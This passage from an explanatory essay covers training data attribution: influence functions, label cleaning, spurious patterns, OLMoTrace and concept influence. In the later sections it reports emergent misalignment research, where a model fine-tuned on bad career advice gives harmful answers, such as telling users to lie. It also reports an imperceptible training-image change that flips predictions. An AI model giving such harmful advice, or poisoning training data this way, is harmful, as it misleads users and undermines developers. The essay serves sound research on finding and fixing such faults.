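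Even so, those participants had a point. If a logistic regression raises a defendant's score for being young, that is because other young people in the training data reoffended. Anyone who objects to suffering for what others did has as much reason to object to this score as to a comparison with 22 strangers. The objection applies to statistical prediction in general, and supporting examples make it easier to see. An accurate explanation doesn't answer the objection, because people can understand exactly how a prediction works and still think it's wrong to use it. They might reasonably accept such predictions for car insurance and reject them for bail.

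A few examples also can't show whether the training data represent people fairly. Sarah sees one driver who resembles her, but she doesn't learn whether the insurer has many records of women her age or hardly any. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) tested descriptions of the whole training set, including its demographics and possible problems. In first interviews about an early version, 16 of 17 people thought the descriptions could affect their trust in a system. One said the information would increase trust unless it revealed gaps or errors in the data, as it should. But a participant who had experience building such systems suggested leaving out the list of problems, because people would complain whether or not the system was fair.

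## Using supporting examples to find faults in training data

A customer who doubts a supporting example can only complain about it. The developer who maintains the model can look it up, correct it and retrain. Suppose an estate agency's model values a house at 337,100, although similar houses nearby have sold for about 400,000. The developer lists the supporting sales:

| Sale | Recorded price | Example weight | Contribution |
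|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 0.5 | 200,000 |
| B | 430,000 | 0.3 | 129,000 |
| C | 40,500 | 0.2 | 8,100 |

The contract for sale C shows a price of 405,000, so somebody dropped a zero. With the right price and the same weights, C contributes 81,000 and the valuation rises to 410,000. The developer should still retrain, because the wrong price may also have affected how the model groups houses, and then recheck other valuations that relied on C.

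Few faults are this obvious. If somebody had recorded sale C at 350,000, the valuation would have been 399,000 and nobody would have checked it. Duplicates are easy to spot when both copies appear in the list, though influence functions can miss them. The hardest faults to find involve no wrong records. If every house with solar panels in the training data is in one expensive suburb, the model may overvalue panels everywhere else. To find this fault, the developer has to notice what the supporting sales have in common.

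### Deciding which labels to check

A developer can look for wrong labels before seeing a wrong prediction. In 2017, Koh and Liang tested whether influence could show which labels to check first. They took 4,147 emails, switched 10% of the labels between "spam" and "not spam" at random, and trained a logistic regression on the words. They then ranked each email by its influence on itself, the estimated rise in the model's loss on that email if it were removed from the training data. Wrongly labelled emails tend to score high because the other emails point to the opposite label.

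Working down this list uncovered the switched labels faster than checking emails at random or starting with those the model fitted worst. The influence of outliers is a nuisance in explanations but useful here. However, Koh and Liang simulated the inspector and assumed that every wrong label would be recognised on sight. A real inspector would hesitate over newsletters and special offers. The labels were also switched at random, which scattered the errors. If hundreds of users had marked the same newsletter as spam, those emails would support one another, and each would probably have little influence on itself.

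*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports a later automatic test with images, in which finding a mislabelled example this way required checking an average of 11% of the training set, or 1,100 images in a set of 10,000.

Koh and Liang also created a fault that involved no wrong labels. They used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 who hadn't, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. The model's coefficients did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

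A developer who saw those four records might realise that the data contained too few children. The remedy would be to add more records of children, but deleting the three that had pushed the prediction the wrong way would leave the model with only one child to learn from. Koh and Liang knew what they had removed, so the case doesn't show how many developers would reach the right conclusion.

### Checking labels in pairs

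Labels often arrive gradually, from people who make mistakes. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, propose a method called CINCER that questions doubtful labels and gives a training example as the reason:

1. When a new labelled example arrives, subtract the model's probability for the given label from its probability for the class it predicts.
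2. If the difference is under a threshold (0.2 in the experiments), accept the label.
3. Otherwise, look among the training examples of the predicted class for the one with the most estimated influence against the given label.
4. Show both examples to a person, who can relabel either or both, and retrain the model.

Suppose somebody labels a new digit as a 1, but the model gives it a probability of 0.1 of being a 1 and 0.7 of being a 7. Because these differ by 0.6, the system shows the person the new digit next to a training image labelled 7. If that image really shows a 7, the new label is probably wrong. If it shows a 1, the training label is wrong and may have led the model to predict a 7. A system that checks only new labels would never correct that training label.

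Teso and colleagues randomly corrupted 20% of the training labels in five datasets of images, text and tables. CINCER found about 75% of the wrong labels, while the other methods found about 50%. Only about 5% of CINCER's questions concerned two correct labels. Choosing the nearest neighbour in step 3 produced less accurate models, even on a dataset where it corrected as many labels, so an influential example seems more useful than a similar one for cleaning data.

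Teso and colleagues mention no human annotators, so the corrections presumably came from the original labels. This leaves out the important risk that the second example could mislead an annotator. That example always belongs to the class the model predicts, and examples chosen that way made people more willing to accept wrong labels for dogs and birds. An annotator might see an Eskimo dog next to a convincing malamute and change a correct label to a wrong one.

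### Looking for a misleading pattern

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) found a suspicious pattern behind a model's correct answer. They trained a version of the language model BERT on 10,000 pairs of sentences to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. The model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary."

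The two sentences in each of the most influential training pairs shared many words, though none of the pairs were about managers or secretaries. One paired a sentence with an exact copy of itself, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The model might be counting shared words instead of using the grammar. If so, it could also accept "The manager encouraged the secretary", which doesn't follow.

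To go beyond a handful of pairs, Han and colleagues modeled the share of words that each training pair's sentences had in common as *a* + *bs* + *cs*², where *s* is the pair's influence. A positive *c* means that overlap is greatest among the pairs that most support the answer and those that most oppose it. The average *c* was about 0.0033 for test pairs designed to have complete overlap but only 0.00065 for ordinary ones, so the model seemed to rely on overlap much less in ordinary sentences.

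Han and colleagues read the examples themselves, and they knew what to look for because earlier researchers had suspected word overlap. They also say that finding a pattern among the influential examples is "necessary" but not "sufficient" to conclude that the model uses it. For instance, pairs with high overlap may also be unusually short, and the model could be using length instead.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested real people, including some who had no such suspicion. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers were sound, while others relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training images of one class. The researchers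 warned one group of participants about such signals but not the other. These are the median ratings:

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

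People who saw influential training images gave the same median rating to sound and faulty models, whether or not they had been warned. The images made people who had not been warned more doubtful of both. The only people who clearly rejected the faulty models were those who had been warned and saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept specified in advance, such as a striped pattern.

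The supporting examples may well contain evidence of a fault even when people miss it. In an automatic test in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 91% of the most influential training images had the same misleading background as the image being explained. But a developer would have to pick an image with that background to explain. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise choosing a test image that contains the suspected signal, which is little help to a developer who doesn't suspect one.

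### Tracing a language model's words

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, so their training documents often have no class label to correct. The fault might instead be a false statement, a private phone number or bad advice somewhere among billions of documents.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that lets anyone search the training data behind an answer. (A different Liu trained networks to match human judgments of similarity.) It covers the full training data of OLMo, a family of open language models. For the largest, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

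1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long and unusual. An answer of 458 tokens keeps at most 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
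4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by the words they share with the question and answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool can look up part of an answer like a word in a dictionary, since the longest match must be next to the place where that part would go.

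*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of an answer about the singer Celine Dion. The matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". A user can open the matching documents and see whether they look reliable.

A match doesn't show that the document influenced the answer, and Liu and colleagues tell users not to interpret it that way. Many biographies could contain the same phrase, and removing any one of them might not change the answer. The model could also have learned the fact from documents that word it differently. In one of Liu and colleagues' own examples, OLMo solved a competition problem using a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found the same line in the training data. But a model that had learned the formula from other problems would write that line too.

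Matching can also miss important sources. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks it into short fragments that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the relevance of the documents, not their influence. One expert rated the top five documents for each of 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked document averaged 1.90. The same gap between relevance and influence affects research on more elaborate methods. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, but the benchmark it uses gives credit for finding texts that express the same fact. A good search engine could do well on that benchmark without any information about the model.

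Finding a matching training example is enough to justify fixing some faults. A developer should remove someone's private phone number from the training data, for example, whether or not it influenced a particular answer. Disputes over copyright or blame are harder because influence may matter, and different methods can attribute the same output to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. *DataDignity* (2026) presents its rankings as evidence for a person to review, not as proof that a document caused an output.

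Retraining without the document would be a better test, but it takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check influence estimates by retraining.

### Harmful examples with no obvious pattern

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained their models in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, which makes their study an unusually good test of what a developer can learn from influential examples. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad material also gives harmful answers on other subjects. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions on subjects such as medical emergencies, family quarrels and what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

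To measure influence, Paulo and colleagues estimated how far each piece of advice pushed the model towards the more harmful of its own answers to each question. They then removed a fifth of the advice and retrained:

| Advice removed | Answers judged misaligned |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

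Even the least influential advice was harmful, since a model trained only on it still became misaligned. But the influence scores clearly contained information that a direct judgment of harmfulness missed. When the researchers used WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text, to choose what to remove, removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

The next step is to read the examples. Paulo and colleagues print ten of the most influential and the ten least influential. One from each group answers nearly the same question, about how to explain a three-year career gap and meet people in a new city. The influential answer tells the user to claim to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, and adds that Seattle prohibits networking meetups. The least influential one suggests blaming the gap on the pace of technological change and visiting as many coffee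 shops as possible in Amsterdam.

Only one of the ten influential answers tells the user to lie, so advice to lie doesn't explain the influence of the other nine. The influential advice may instead be more absurd. Many of the printed examples fit this explanation, such as the one telling an architect to prepare for data analysis by drawing more detailed blueprints. But both lists include answers that tell people not to bother with formal education.

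Paulo and colleagues tested guesses like these on more examples than the ones they printed. They had a language model score the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the relationship was only moderate. Choosing training examples by these scores also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. The researchers say they found no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

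An example's influence depends on the model as well as the text, so reading the text may not fully explain it. Rankings of the same career advice by influence were negatively correlated between some pairs of models, but correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between repeated runs of one model. Koh and Liang had shown an extreme version of this with images. By changing one training image too slightly for anyone to see, they could reverse a network's prediction for 57% of the test images it had classified correctly.

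*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of tracing behaviour to training data is explanation. Paulo and colleagues' scores didn't provide an explanation, but they were useful because a developer can remove the highest-scoring examples and check whether the model improves. Without an explanation, though, the developer can't tell the people who write the data what to avoid next time. Reading the top examples is still a reasonable way to come up with ideas, as long as someone then tests each idea on the rest of the data or by retraining.

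Even a list that looks informative may reveal little about the behaviour in question. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used rewards during training to teach a small language model to answer one nonsense word with another, so the responsible training answers were known. Ranking training steps only by the size of their gradients, ignoring the behaviour, picked out the responsible steps at more than four times the chance rate. In two of three runs, this ranking matched or beat the best method aimed at the behaviour. Developers should compare a list against a ranking by gradient size before interpreting it.

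### Concepts and groups instead of single examples

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, also distrust reading the top examples, because readers disagree about what they see, miss patterns and find what they expect. Their method traces a concept, rather than a particular answer, to training examples. A concept is a direction in the model's embedding, given by a list of numbers *v*. If *a*(*x*) is the embedding of a text *x*, then *v* · *a*(*x*) is large when the text has the relevant trait, such as malice. The method uses the ordinary influence formula but replaces the gradient of the loss on one answer with the gradient of *v* · *a*(*x*).

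Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each half harmless and half faulty, by removing the examples with the highest scores and retraining. Tracing the concept worked better than ordinary influence. A shortcut that ranks training texts by *v* · *a* took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 20 minutes, and often did nearly as well. The shortcut sometimes failed when the training data were very different from the behaviour, as when training on mistakes in school mathematics made a model malicious.

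They also sorted training examples into groups, each with a readable description, using features that a separate program had found inside another language model. For a test question about how to take revenge on someone, ordinary influence pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while concept influence pointed to conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. Removing whole groups selected using concept influence also changed the model's malice more than removing those selected using ordinary influence.

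The second list sounds much more like an explanation, but that is partly because Kowal and colleagues had already asked about malice. The descriptions also come from a different model and may not match the distinctions that the trained model makes. A developer has to name the concept before tracing it, so the method suits someone investigating a known problem. It offers less to someone like Adebayo and colleagues' unwarned participants, who had a faulty model and didn't know what to look for.
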